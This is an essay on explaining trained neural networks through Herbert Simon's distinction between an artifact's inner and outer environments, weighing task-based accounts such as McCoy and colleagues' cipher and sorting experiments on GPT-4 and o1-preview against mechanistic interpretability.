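# Explaining trained neural networks as artifacts: task demands, internal structure and Herbert Simon's sciences of the artificial

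## Simon's account of artifacts and how it applies to a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer system that gets its behavior from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for, but their makers often cannot explain why a given network does what it does. One proposal for explaining such systems predates most of them and comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics and helped found the field of artificial intelligence.

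Simon (1996) argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, that a well-adapted system's behavior mostly reflects its environment, and that its internal structure becomes visible mainly where adaptation falls short. If this holds for neural networks, someone who wants to explain a network should begin with what its training demanded and can leave much of its internal structure unexamined. Otherwise, they have to study that structure.

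### Goal, artifact and environment

Simon used "artificial" in a neutral sense, for what people make as opposed to what nature supplies. The term covers farms, breeds of cattle and written symbols as well as machines. He wrote that human beings synthesize artifacts "though not always or usually with full forethought". Neural networks can therefore count as artifacts even though, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), engineers still train them with methods they found largely through trial and error.

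In Simon's analysis, whether an artifact fulfils its purpose depends on a relation among three terms: the goal, the character of the artifact, and the environment in which it performs. A clock's goal is to tell time. Its character is an arrangement of gears and springs or, for a sundial, of a plate and a shadow. Whether that arrangement works depends on the environment. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter, and a clock that keeps good time on a mantelpiece may fail on a pitching ship.

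He then described the artifact as a meeting point, or interface, between two environments. The *inner environment* is the substance and organization of the artifact itself, and the *outer environment* is the surroundings it operates in. When the two suit each other, the artifact serves its purpose. This division doesn't require a human maker, and Simon also applied it to birds and anything else that evolution has fitted to a situation.

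### Predicting behavior from the outside

Many Arctic animals have white fur, and the usual explanation is that white animals escape detection more easily in snow. Simon noticed that this explanation requires little knowledge of biology. Someone who looks at the snow can predict the animals' color knowing only that they are often hostile to one another, guide their behavior by sight, and adapt. But he added that the advantage of white fur in snow explains the color only when combined with natural selection, or some other process that adapts animals to their surroundings.

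Economists reason about firms in the same way. They assume that a firm maximizes profit and predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax, without examining how its managers make decisions. Systems with quite different inner environments can therefore reach the same goal in similar surroundings, as airplanes and birds do, or weight-driven and battery-driven clocks. Simon also saw an advantage in the other direction, because a good design often shields the inner system from most details outside. A ship's chronometer, for example, keeps the right time however the ship moves.

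Simon's most concrete example is a 1919 patent for a motor controller on a planing machine, whose bed slides back and forth. Lugs on the bed push a lever at each end of the travel, and the lever reverses the motor. The pattern of the motor's direction over time depends on the distance between the lugs and hardly at all on how the switches are wired. Simon concluded that the behavior of a properly designed system "takes on the shape of the task environment", and that one can predict it just by asking what a rationally designed system would do in those circumstances.

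### Where the inside shows

A design requires both a goal and an inner system that can meet it. "Means for scratching diamonds" states a goal, but there is no design until somebody finds a material hard enough. Often a design meets its goal only approximately, and then, in Simon's phrase, the properties of the inner system "show through". The artifact's behavior depends partly on the task and partly on its *limiting properties*, the features of the inner system that prevent perfect adaptation. Simon gives the examples of an overloaded bridge and a motor that is required to reverse faster than electromagnetic and mechanical laws allow. The motor's response begins to depend on how it is built. An observer of such cases learns about the parts of the structure that limited performance and may learn nothing about the rest.

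Simon gives this point more weight in the preface to the second edition, which the third reprints, than in the first chapter. A firm or a machine would have behaved differently in different circumstances, so it is not obvious what an empirical science of artificial things could discover beyond what the circumstances called for. Simon first met this problem in the study of administration, which he compared to acting because a good actor's performance varies with the role. The perfectly rational agent of economic theory is the extreme case, an actor so skillful that we can learn from his conduct what the environment requires of him but nothing about his own mind. Simon answered that the empirical content of such a science comes from the system's *inability* to adapt perfectly, which in humans he called the limits of rationality.

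When a system is well adapted to its task, an observer can predict its behavior from the task without knowing how the system works inside. For the same reason, its successful behavior reveals little about its internal structure, and an observer who wants to learn about that structure has to find where the system fails. It is therefore a mistake to cite Simon in support of the view that internals do not matter.

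### The ant and the human being

An ant crossing a beach toward its nest climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, stops and turns again, leaving an irregular path that is hard to describe. Simon suggested that the irregularity comes from the beach. The ant has a general sense of where home is but cannot foresee the obstacles, so it deals with each one as it reaches it. Another small creature with the same home might leave much the same path, and so might an ant-sized machine with similar senses and a few rules such as "climb steep slopes obliquely".

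He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, which can be tested by checking whether a few simple properties of the ant are enough to explain its path on this beach and others like it. The great complexity of the ant's cells does not count against the hypothesis, because most of the cellular detail may not affect the path.

Simon then argued that people, like the ant, are quite simple when considered as behaving systems, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behavior comes from their environment. He qualified the claim by limiting it to thinking and by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment. The second qualification has large consequences for language models.

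Simon took his evidence from puzzles and memory experiments. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver must find the digits that make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT correct. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters, far too many for a person to try. A solver who assigns digits one letter at a time from the right, and abandons a branch as soon as it leads to a contradiction, has only 68 branches to search. Looking for the most constrained columns removes nearly all the search. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T must be 0. The column O + E = O can then hold only if E is 9. A few more steps of this kind leave six possibilities.

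Simon pointed out that once the solver has chosen a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the puzzle. The one limitation of the solver that does show is short-term memory, which holds so little that people lose track of where they are and which assignments they made provisionally. Drawing on other experiments, he put its capacity at about seven familiar units, or "chunks", and at two if the person is interrupted. For a reader of English, CAT is one chunk and the nonsense syllable QUV is three. Moving a new chunk into long-term memory takes about eight seconds. He held that these few numbers are nearly the only facts about the inner system that such experiments reveal. He classed the strategies as learned, and therefore artificial.

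That evidence is narrower than the hypothesis because it comes from tasks with clear goals and short solutions. Simon granted that other tasks reveal other parameters. In mental multiplication, for example, elementary operations and storing intermediate results account for perhaps half the time people take. *Lifeworld Analysis* also objects that, in their work on problem solving, Simon and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell reduced the environment to the formal structure of choices in a search, and so blurred the line between agent and environment. The ant hypothesis depends on that line because it divides the complexity of behavior between the two.

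### What a neural network is

*The New Associationism* (2026) describes the basic components of a network as simple units, each active to some degree at any moment. In the networks relevant here, the units are arranged in many layers. Each unit computes its activity from the activity of units in earlier layers, multiplied by adjustable numbers called *weights*. The *architecture* specifies how many layers there are, what connects to what, and which operations come between. People choose the architecture, but they don't individually choose the weights, of which a large network has billions.

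Training sets the weights using a *training objective*, the quantity that training pushes the network to improve, and examples from a *training distribution*, the population of situations or texts that the examples come from. The objective and the distribution together make up the *training task*. For each batch of examples, a procedure called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the objective. The training program then moves all the weights a small step in the better direction.

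For a language model the main objective is to predict the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that it assigned to "mat": about 0.7 if *q* was one half, about 2.3 if *q* was one tenth. Now let *p* stand for the frequencies with which words actually follow each context in the training distribution, and *q* for the network's probabilities. The average penalty splits into two parts:

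average penalty = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

The first part, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no network can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and it is zero only where the two agree. A network with zero divergence would be Simon's supremely skillful actor. On its training distribution, its outputs would reflect the statistics of the text and nothing of its architecture or weights. Real networks don't reach zero divergence, and the divergence that remains is one place where the inner environment can show.

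Developers usually train a language model further after this stage. They may have it imitate good answers that people wrote, or collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better and train it toward the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, so the objective is no longer to match the frequencies of words in existing text. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed. A user supplies a *prompt*, the text the model responds to, and the model produces its reply piece by piece, adding each piece to the text from which it computes the next.

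### Fitting the network to Simon's terms

The inner environment is the easiest of Simon's terms to apply to a trained network. It consists of the architecture, the weights and the computations the network carries out. But the training data shaped nearly everything in the weights, so the network's inner environment is in large part a product of its outer environment, which is much less true of the brass in a clock.

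Simon's point that different inner systems can reach the same goal has a counterpart in a thought experiment from *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023). In it, an industry laboratory releases the "Newformer", a language model built on entirely different principles from the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. The Newformer beats every transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks, and independent laboratories confirm the result. Researchers could then ask which behaviors the two kinds of model share. For example, transformers repeat phrases more often than their training text does. If the Newformer did not, the repetition would look like a limitation of transformers. If it did, the shared task might be the cause, though two architectures can also share a limitation. This imaginary example is not evidence about real networks, but it describes the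 kind of comparison that would test Simon's claim on them.

The goal is harder to identify. Prediction, reward in later training, the developer's intention and the user's request could each count as the goal, and satisfying one may not satisfy the others. Training pushes the network toward the training objective, but developers do not train a chatbot because they want text predicted. *Modelling Language* (2024) makes this point against the idea that language models are only models of their training text, arguing that their builders use a prediction task but do not ultimately judge the result by its success at that task.

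The outer environment is the hardest part of Simon's account to apply to a trained network. Simon's ant adapts to the beach as it walks, whereas a network adapts during training and is then used elsewhere. In that respect the network is closer to the Arctic animal's fur. A polar bear in a green enclosure is still white, and the explanation of its color refers to snow that is no longer there. The training distribution, the prompt and the deployment setting could therefore each count as a network's outer environment, and a given behavior may reflect any of them. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* treats the machine as the ant and the enormous body of training data as the beach. The prompt could equally be the beach, since it is the input the finished model responds to.

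*What Do LLMs Model?* (2025) observes that many skeptical accounts of language models explain the models' capabilities chiefly by the richness of the training data. Its examples include the description of the models as "stochastic parrots" and the comparison to an imperfect compression of the training text. These accounts are a strong form of the beach hypothesis. The equation above shows where that hypothesis is incomplete. The divergence term averages over contexts that occur in the training distribution, so it places no direct demand on how a network responds to a context that never occurs there. Two networks that match the distribution equally well may respond to such a context quite differently.

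### From Simon to the study of machine behavior

Simon also proposed studying computers empirically, as one would study rabbits or chipmunks. His example was time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once. The designers' predictions of how such systems would perform were badly wrong, and to make progress they had to build the systems and observe them. Neural networks can be studied the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the theory of these networks as having moved from a largely mathematical study of what is possible toward explaining complex empirical systems.

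Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, extended Simon's program to AI systems as a whole. They opened their review with his question whether there can be a science of artificial things, and proposed a field that would study AI systems as a class of actors with characteristic behavior. They argued that measuring benchmark performance is not enough for this, and that reading the code is not enough either, because the code that specifies a model's architecture and training can be short and simple while the resulting model is opaque even to the people who produced it.

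Rahwan and colleagues borrowed their framework from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about animal behavior. He asked what mechanism produces a behavior, how it developed in the individual, what function keeps it in existence, and how it evolved. A poker program's play may come from how it represents the state of the game (mechanism), and an image classifier's errors may come from the choice of training images (development). Function, for Rahwan and colleagues, concerns why a kind of machine persists in its human surroundings, for example because companies that use it do well. This is broader than the training task, so a functional explanation in their sense differs somewhat from Simon's explanation of white fur. They expected answers to the four questions to complement one another, including on whether the data, the algorithm or both together produce a given behavior.

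In the blog post *Minds, Machines and Herbert Simon* (2021), a researcher admires the review but suspects that it treats "artificial" in Simon's title as meaning the same thing as in "artificial intelligence". That reading would affect what one takes from Simon, because his argument about adaptation and its limits covers clocks and firms, and would apply to a neural network that nobody called intelligent.

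Researchers who try to explain trained networks fall roughly into four camps. The first explains a network's behavior as what a system well adapted to the training task would do. The second explains it by the computations inside the trained network, and draws on mechanistic interpretability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer networks and identify their internal algorithms, features and concepts, a problem still unsolved at the scale of billions of weights. The third camp, the closest to Simon's own position, explains behavior by both the task and the limits of the machine performing it. The fourth looks to the course of training, because a network's behavior can depend on the path by which its weights reached their final values.

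They part over five questions:

- Is the outer environment of a language model its training data, its prompt, the setting in which it works, or some combination of these?
- When several solutions fit the training data equally well, what makes a network arrive at one of them?
- Do a network's failures under difficult conditions reveal its internal structure, as Simon's account predicts, or do they reflect the task it was training for?
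- As networks become more capable, does the task fix more of what goes on inside them, or does it leave their internals free to differ?
- Can someone who knows only the training data and the objective predict a model's dispositions, that is, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, including in conditions that it has not yet met?

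## The case for explaining behavior by the training task

Task-based explanation starts from what training demanded of a network. Its defenders argue that researchers usually know a network's training objective and roughly what its training data contained, whereas it is very hard to work out a procedure from billions of weights. The approach comes from cognitive science, which has the same difficulty with the human mind. Defenders need not claim that the training task explains everything, but they do argue that knowing the objective and data is enough to predict failures that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for.

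### Marr's levels and Anderson's rational analysis

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The *computational level* covers what problem the system solves and why, the *algorithmic level* covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, two machines might both decode messages in which each letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. They are the same at the computational level, because both recover the original message from the coded one. If one counts back 13 letters each time and the other looks up each letter in a stored table, they differ at the algorithmic level. Either procedure could run on silicon chips or brass wheels, which would be a difference at the implementation level.

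Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, apply this division to an old dispute about whether minds and networks follow rules. They argue that grammar and logic belong to the computational level, because they describe problems that people and language models both have to solve, and that the processes inside a network belong to the algorithmic level. A rule of grammar can therefore be part of a correct explanation of what a network does even if no part of the network stores that rule.

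The psychologist John R. Anderson developed a related method, *rational analysis*, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He described the problem a mind solves in terms of its goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and its computational limits. The analyst works out what behavior would serve the goal well under those conditions and then checks whether people behave that way. Simon used the goal and the environment to predict the color of Arctic animals. The computational limits are part of the inner environment. Bounded optimality relies on them much more heavily, because it is defined by the best behavior that one particular machine can produce.

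McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this method to large language models and named it the *teleological approach*, after *telos*, the Greek word for goal. Their example from biology resembles Simon's white fur but compares two species. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later. They did better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on stored seeds. The difference in how much the birds rely on stored seeds explains the difference in their spatial memory, without any need to examine their brains.

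For a language model, Anderson's goal becomes the training objective (McCoy and colleagues call it the "training task"), the environment becomes the training distribution, and the computational limits become the architecture. The models they studied had to predict the next word of internet text with the mechanisms available in a transformer. *Autoregression* in their title is another name for this kind of prediction. Developers had also trained these models to follow instructions, but McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis because it is much shorter. They conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction training does.

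*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the work of McCoy and colleagues as an analysis at Marr's computational level. McCoy and colleagues note that, of Marr's three levels, only the algorithmic one is unclear in a language model. People know what the model had to learn and which elementary operations it performs, but not what procedure those operations together carry out.

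### Why probability should matter where it is irrelevant

People use language models for many tasks other than predicting text, and a system adapted to one purpose may perform another oddly. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain. The mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, and walking upright strains it in ways that make sense only given its earlier use. The researchers then ask what similar problems a next-word predictor would have when decoding a cipher.

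Take the coded message as the input and each possible decoding as an output. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of a decoding given the coded message. On the right, the *likelihood* P(input | output) measures how well the coded message fits that decoding. The *prior* P(output) measures how probable the decoding is as a piece of text, regardless of the message.

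For a cipher, the prior should make no difference. Only one decoding fits, so every other decoding has a likelihood of zero, which stays zero however large the prior it is multiplied by. But a network has to estimate likelihoods from its training examples, and its estimates are rarely perfect. Wrong decodings then get a likelihood above zero, and the prior can affect which decoding the network produces.

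One of the test sentences shows how large the effect can be. McCoy and colleagues took the ordinary sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it" and changed "come" to "code". In a cipher with a shift of 13, "code" becomes "pbqr" and "come" becomes "pbzr", so a perfect decoder could not confuse them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network reads the cipher imperfectly and the coded message favors "code" over "come" by only 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose also that the sentence with "come" is 100 times likelier as text. The right answer then receives

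(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100) = 0.6 / 40.6 ≈ 1.5%

The network nearly always gives the wrong answer, although its reading of the cipher favors the right one. If it read the cipher better, so that the message favored "code" by 0.999 to 0.001, the right answer would have a probability of about 91%. If it made no errors, the prior would have no effect. The prior's effect should therefore shrink as a model gets better at a task, and last longest on answers that are very improbable as text.

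Relying on the prior in this way makes sense given the training task. When a passage of ordinary text is garbled or ambiguous, the more likely reading is usually right, so a good predictor should favor it. Doing so also corrects typing errors, and it does harm only when the user actually meant "code".

McCoy and colleagues drew two more predictions from the same reasoning. A model should do worse on tasks that are rare in its training text, even when they are no more complicated than common ones, because it has fewer examples for estimating the likelihood. The probability of the input should matter too, but less, because networks usually generalize well to new inputs. An unusual input should cause trouble only where the answer depends on that particular input having appeared in training. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave like a system that calculates a prior and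 a likelihood separately, so the predictions don't require the network to perform those calculations.

In Simon's terms, the prior comes from the outer environment, since it reflects the text that people write. The prior can distort an answer only because of the inner environment, since a network that decoded the cipher perfectly would show no such effect. The prediction therefore relies on one fact about the inner environment, that the network decodes the cipher imperfectly, but not on the reason for it.

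### The experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks can be done with a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. The researchers took 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable sentences by replacing some words with unlikely ones that kept the grammar intact ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make the least probable material. OpenAI has not released its training data, so they estimated how common each task is by searching large public collections of web text.

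The results date from 2023 and describe models that developers have long since replaced. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Probable answer or common version | Improbable answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (shuffled words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (shuffled words) |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% (ordinary sentence) | 28% (shuffled words) |
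| Translate English into Pig Latin | 42% (commonest variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |
| Apply a linear function | 33% (9/5 *x* + 32) | 0% (7/5 *x* + 31) |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text contains many worked examples of it. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", which turns "frog" into "ogfray". Its four variants differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel, but GPT-4 was more accurate on the variants that are more common in web text.

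Shift ciphers separate frequency from difficulty especially well, because all 25 possible shifts use the same operation. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. If the difficulty lay in counting along the alphabet, accuracy for a shift of 2 would have fallen between the other two. People often use a shift of 1 to illustrate ciphers, a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and below 3% on all the others.

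Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at sorting into alphabetical order. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order differ in frequency only by a factor of about 1.5. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), whereas a general weakness at sorting backwards would have made it worse at descending order too. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the correct number in web text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the size of that number (0.70).

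The models' wrong answers also fit the equation. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word in an ordinary sentence, both models gave the likelier original word more often than the correct one. For a sentence about names that people "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 wrote "changed". GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and often produced unrelated famous sayings instead, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This is expected, because a model that learns almost nothing from the coded message has only the prior to rely on.

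A preference for probable text does not explain every error. Where the correct answer began "This decision was influenced", GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered", even though "decryption" is a rarer word than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute the change to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and apparently made related words more likely throughout the answer.

Input probability had little effect on performance in most tasks, as predicted. The exception was a task in which the model had to give a public figure's date of birth. No procedure can work out a birthday from a name, so the model can give the date only if it appeared in the training data. Input probability was expected to matter under this condition.

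*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, models from three other companies. Output probability had a statistically significant effect in all but two cases. Gemini decoded no ciphers under any condition, so no difference could appear, and Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well for common and rare words. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general procedure than the others, though it still did especially well at a shift of 13. Prompting GPT-4 to work step by step made its decoding more accurate, but the pattern remained.

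These experiments show that probability and frequency affected the models tested, but they are weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular is responsible. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on tasks that were common in its training data. They tested already trained models and did not retrain the same architecture on a different objective, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

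People show some of the same tendencies. Many read the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the mother had given the candle to the daughter. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same items, but they expect people to be much less affected on tasks like these, because people who know an abstract procedure can apply it to any shift.

### Models trained to reason

If the training task explains these failures, changing the task should change them. OpenAI's o1 allowed a partial test of this because OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a *chain of thought*, a series of written steps before the final answer. Users could not read the chain, but they could see how many tokens it contained, which gave researchers a second measure of difficulty.

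McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview on part of the original set of tasks. It was much more accurate than its predecessors, but its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. It also did better with probable answers on the other three tasks that varied answer probability. It tended to use fewer tokens when the answer was probable.

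o1-preview was almost as accurate on rare versions of a task as on common ones. On acronyms, where GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 76% with first letters to 3% with second letters, o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. But it used far more tokens on second letters than on first letters, and more on rare ciphers than on common ones. On Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

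Scores so close to 100% leave little room to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview again did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it decoded common and rare shifts equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better on the common shift when the answer was improbable. The worked example predicts roughly this pattern for a model that has become good, but not perfect, at estimating likelihoods.

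Three later studies give less direct evidence:

- *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to the original design. It tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on shift ciphers and found that they handled English words better than nonsense words. GPT-4o kept its accuracy from the first character to the third only for English words with a shift of 3, the shift that Caesar used, which the study takes as a sign of memorization. Nonsense words also differ from English words in how a model splits them into tokens, so probability may not be the only cause.
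- *CipherBank* (2025) tested models that included DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason. Its examples of errors include fluent text unrelated to the message. For a sentence about an American living in Los Angeles, one model answered "Welcome, once more, securely within." This resembles GPT-4's famous quotations, but isolated examples cannot show that improbable answers are harder.
- *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French in which a cipher had replaced each letter with another. Asked to decipher the text and translate it into English, the model consistently guessed that the original language was English. A strong prior in favor of English would produce this error. So might the English instructions, and the task is hard enough that the model might have failed for other reasons.

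The effect was therefore still present in o1-preview, but none of these three studies establishes it in a newer model, so the question remains open for the strongest models of 2026. Even if the theory is right, accuracy on the original tasks would be a poor test, because a model that solves them nearly perfectly would leave almost no errors for the prior to explain. Harder items and token counts would be more sensitive measures. A model that can write and run a program might avoid the problem altogether, since the program's output does not depend on the prior. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it used code.

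A model's likelier outputs are not generally its more accurate ones. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared methods of *decoding*, the rules for choosing words from a model's probabilities. Adjusting a given method's settings to produce likelier text did not make more of the answers correct. McCoy and colleagues instead compare questions whose correct answers differ in how probable they are as text.

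### Explaining a network by its recipe or its data

Other researchers have tried to explain a trained network by how it was made, but they disagree about which part of that process matters most. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that networks are best understood through their objectives, learning rules and architectures. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can summarize.

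Lillicrap and Kording hold that understanding requires a description short enough to communicate. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways, but nobody has found a similarly short set for Go. They expect most knowledge of the world to resemble Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, and no formula generates such facts. Because a capable network gets most of its information from a world like this, there may be no short description of its trained weights, whereas the code that produced them is already short.

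Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about what people can understand, not what determines a network's behavior. Someone who knows the recipe can build a similar network and modify it sensibly, but cannot predict from it how the network will classify a particular picture. The recipe also leaves out the contents of the data, which they say nobody can communicate in any straightforward way. Their position is only partly task-based, because the recipe includes learning rules and architectures, which are not demands of the outer environment. They limit their argument to the present and allow that researchers may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

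The engineer James Betker titled a blog post *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*. Taken literally, this means that architecture matters only for how well a network absorbs its data, and that two capable networks trained on the same data should behave alike. The five models that McCoy and colleagues tested fit this loosely, since four companies built them and most of the results lean in the same direction. But testing the claim would require models with different architectures and the same data, whereas these models had similar architectures and their data differed in undisclosed ways.

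Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer designed their Newformer thought experiment for this kind of comparison. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* they want researchers to describe what models do, whatever their architecture, before explaining it. McCoy and colleagues regard that work as complementary to theirs. An analysis of a model's training task suggests reasons for the behavior researchers have already cataloged, and so where to look for behavior they have not.

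Saying that a behavior comes from the data explains little until someone identifies which property of the data is responsible. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe research that tries to do this by reducing natural data to the minimum that still produces a behavior. In one such study, Chan and colleagues examined *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They traced this ability to two features of natural data: items come in bursts, so a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, and most kinds of item are rare. Hermann and colleagues examined why image classifiers rely on texture more than people do, and found that the way engineers alter training images can cause this reliance.

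Carvalho and Lampinen also connect this research to rational analysis through a study in which Lampinen and colleagues gave logical problems to people and language models. In both cases, the content of an argument affected judgments of its logic. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but its true conclusion makes it seem valid. Lampinen and colleagues attribute such errors to learning to predict natural data, in which some conclusions hold much more often than others. As with the ciphers, prior probability affects performance on a task whose answer does not depend on it. Unlike the cipher explanation, this one covers people as well as machines, and it replaces separate accounts of errors that had seemed unrelated, including one that attributed performance on a well-known reasoning puzzle to social thinking.

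These studies come closer to establishing causes than comparisons of finished models do, because researchers can change the data and observe the result. But as Carvalho and Lampinen point out, knowing that a behavior arises from a property of the data does not explain how the network produces it. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, a 2020 primer, raises a more basic difficulty. It likens explanation by objective, architecture and training to evolutionary explanation in biology, but concedes that the link from these three factors to the finished network is "typically not rigorous".

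### The charge of adaptationism

Evolutionary explanation has been controversial because it can assign a purpose to a trait that has none, and the same problem applies to networks. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized what they called the adaptationist program. They complained that biologists would divide an animal into traits, propose a purpose for each one, and replace any proposal that failed with another instead of asking whether the trait had a purpose at all. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, which are tapering triangular spaces covered in mosaics. Such spaces arise whenever builders set a dome on rounded arches, even though the mosaics suit them so well that the building might seem designed around them.

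The temptation is at least as strong with language models, because their training text is so large and varied that an ingenious person could find something in it to explain almost any error after the fact. McCoy and colleagues cite Gould and Lewontin, and they do not expect a model's goals to explain all its properties. They also derived their predictions from the training task before testing them. They say that most of their experiments began with why a model has its character, then moved to the strategies it would adopt, and then to the behavior they measured.

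This reply is convincing for their main results. Their analysis implied that input probability should have a smaller effect than output probability, and it gave a condition under which the effect of input probability should grow. An explanation devised afterward could also have fit effects of equal size. The sorting experiment could have contradicted their analysis if the gap found with words had also appeared with numbers. And someone who only wanted to know whether a model could decode a cipher would have tested it on ordinary sentences and missed the weakness.

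The reply is less convincing when a result doesn't fit the theory. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggested that GPT-4's training data might contain a different mixture of documents. That may be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it, and Gould and Lewontin objected to this habit of adjusting the supposed environment to fit the trait. Models with public training data would allow a stricter test. McCoy and colleagues tried one, OLMo, but it was too weak to be useful, scoring 0% on most of the tasks.

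McCoy and colleagues' interpretation of o1-preview has a similar weakness. They explain its higher accuracy by its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability by its training in next-word prediction. If the sensitivity had disappeared, they could have explained that by the training in reasoning too. When developers train a model on several objectives in succession, a task-based explanation can fit many outcomes unless it specifies beforehand how much each objective should contribute. McCoy and colleagues accept that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimization a system has undergone, but do not offer a way to weigh them against each other.

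## The case for explaining behavior by internal mechanism

A network that adds two-digit numbers correctly might have stored the answer to every possible sum, or it might add column by column and carry. Both networks would give the same outputs on the training examples. Given two three-digit numbers, the first would have no stored answer, while the second could use the same procedure. Defenders of mechanism-based explanation use cases like this to argue that many algorithms produce the same outputs on the training distribution, so someone who knows only the task cannot predict what the network will do on other inputs. They therefore try to discover which algorithm the network learned.

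Analyzing the task more carefully would not solve the problem, because even a complete and correct account of the task fits both networks. McCoy and colleagues largely avoided this problem by predicting only what any imperfect predictor of text should do, whatever its procedure. Their method is less useful when two well-adapted networks would behave differently.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

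Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe neural networks as grown rather than built in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the same motive for its research in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, saying that models learn their own strategies and that their developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

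Researchers lack a description of trained networks at Marr's algorithmic level. This gap is unusual because they can read every weight, repeat any experiment exactly and alter any part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for an explanation. It has *behavioral faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity from layer to layer. If a network had stored the answers to addition problems, the schoolbook method of addition could be behaviorally faithful to it but would not be explanatorily faithful.

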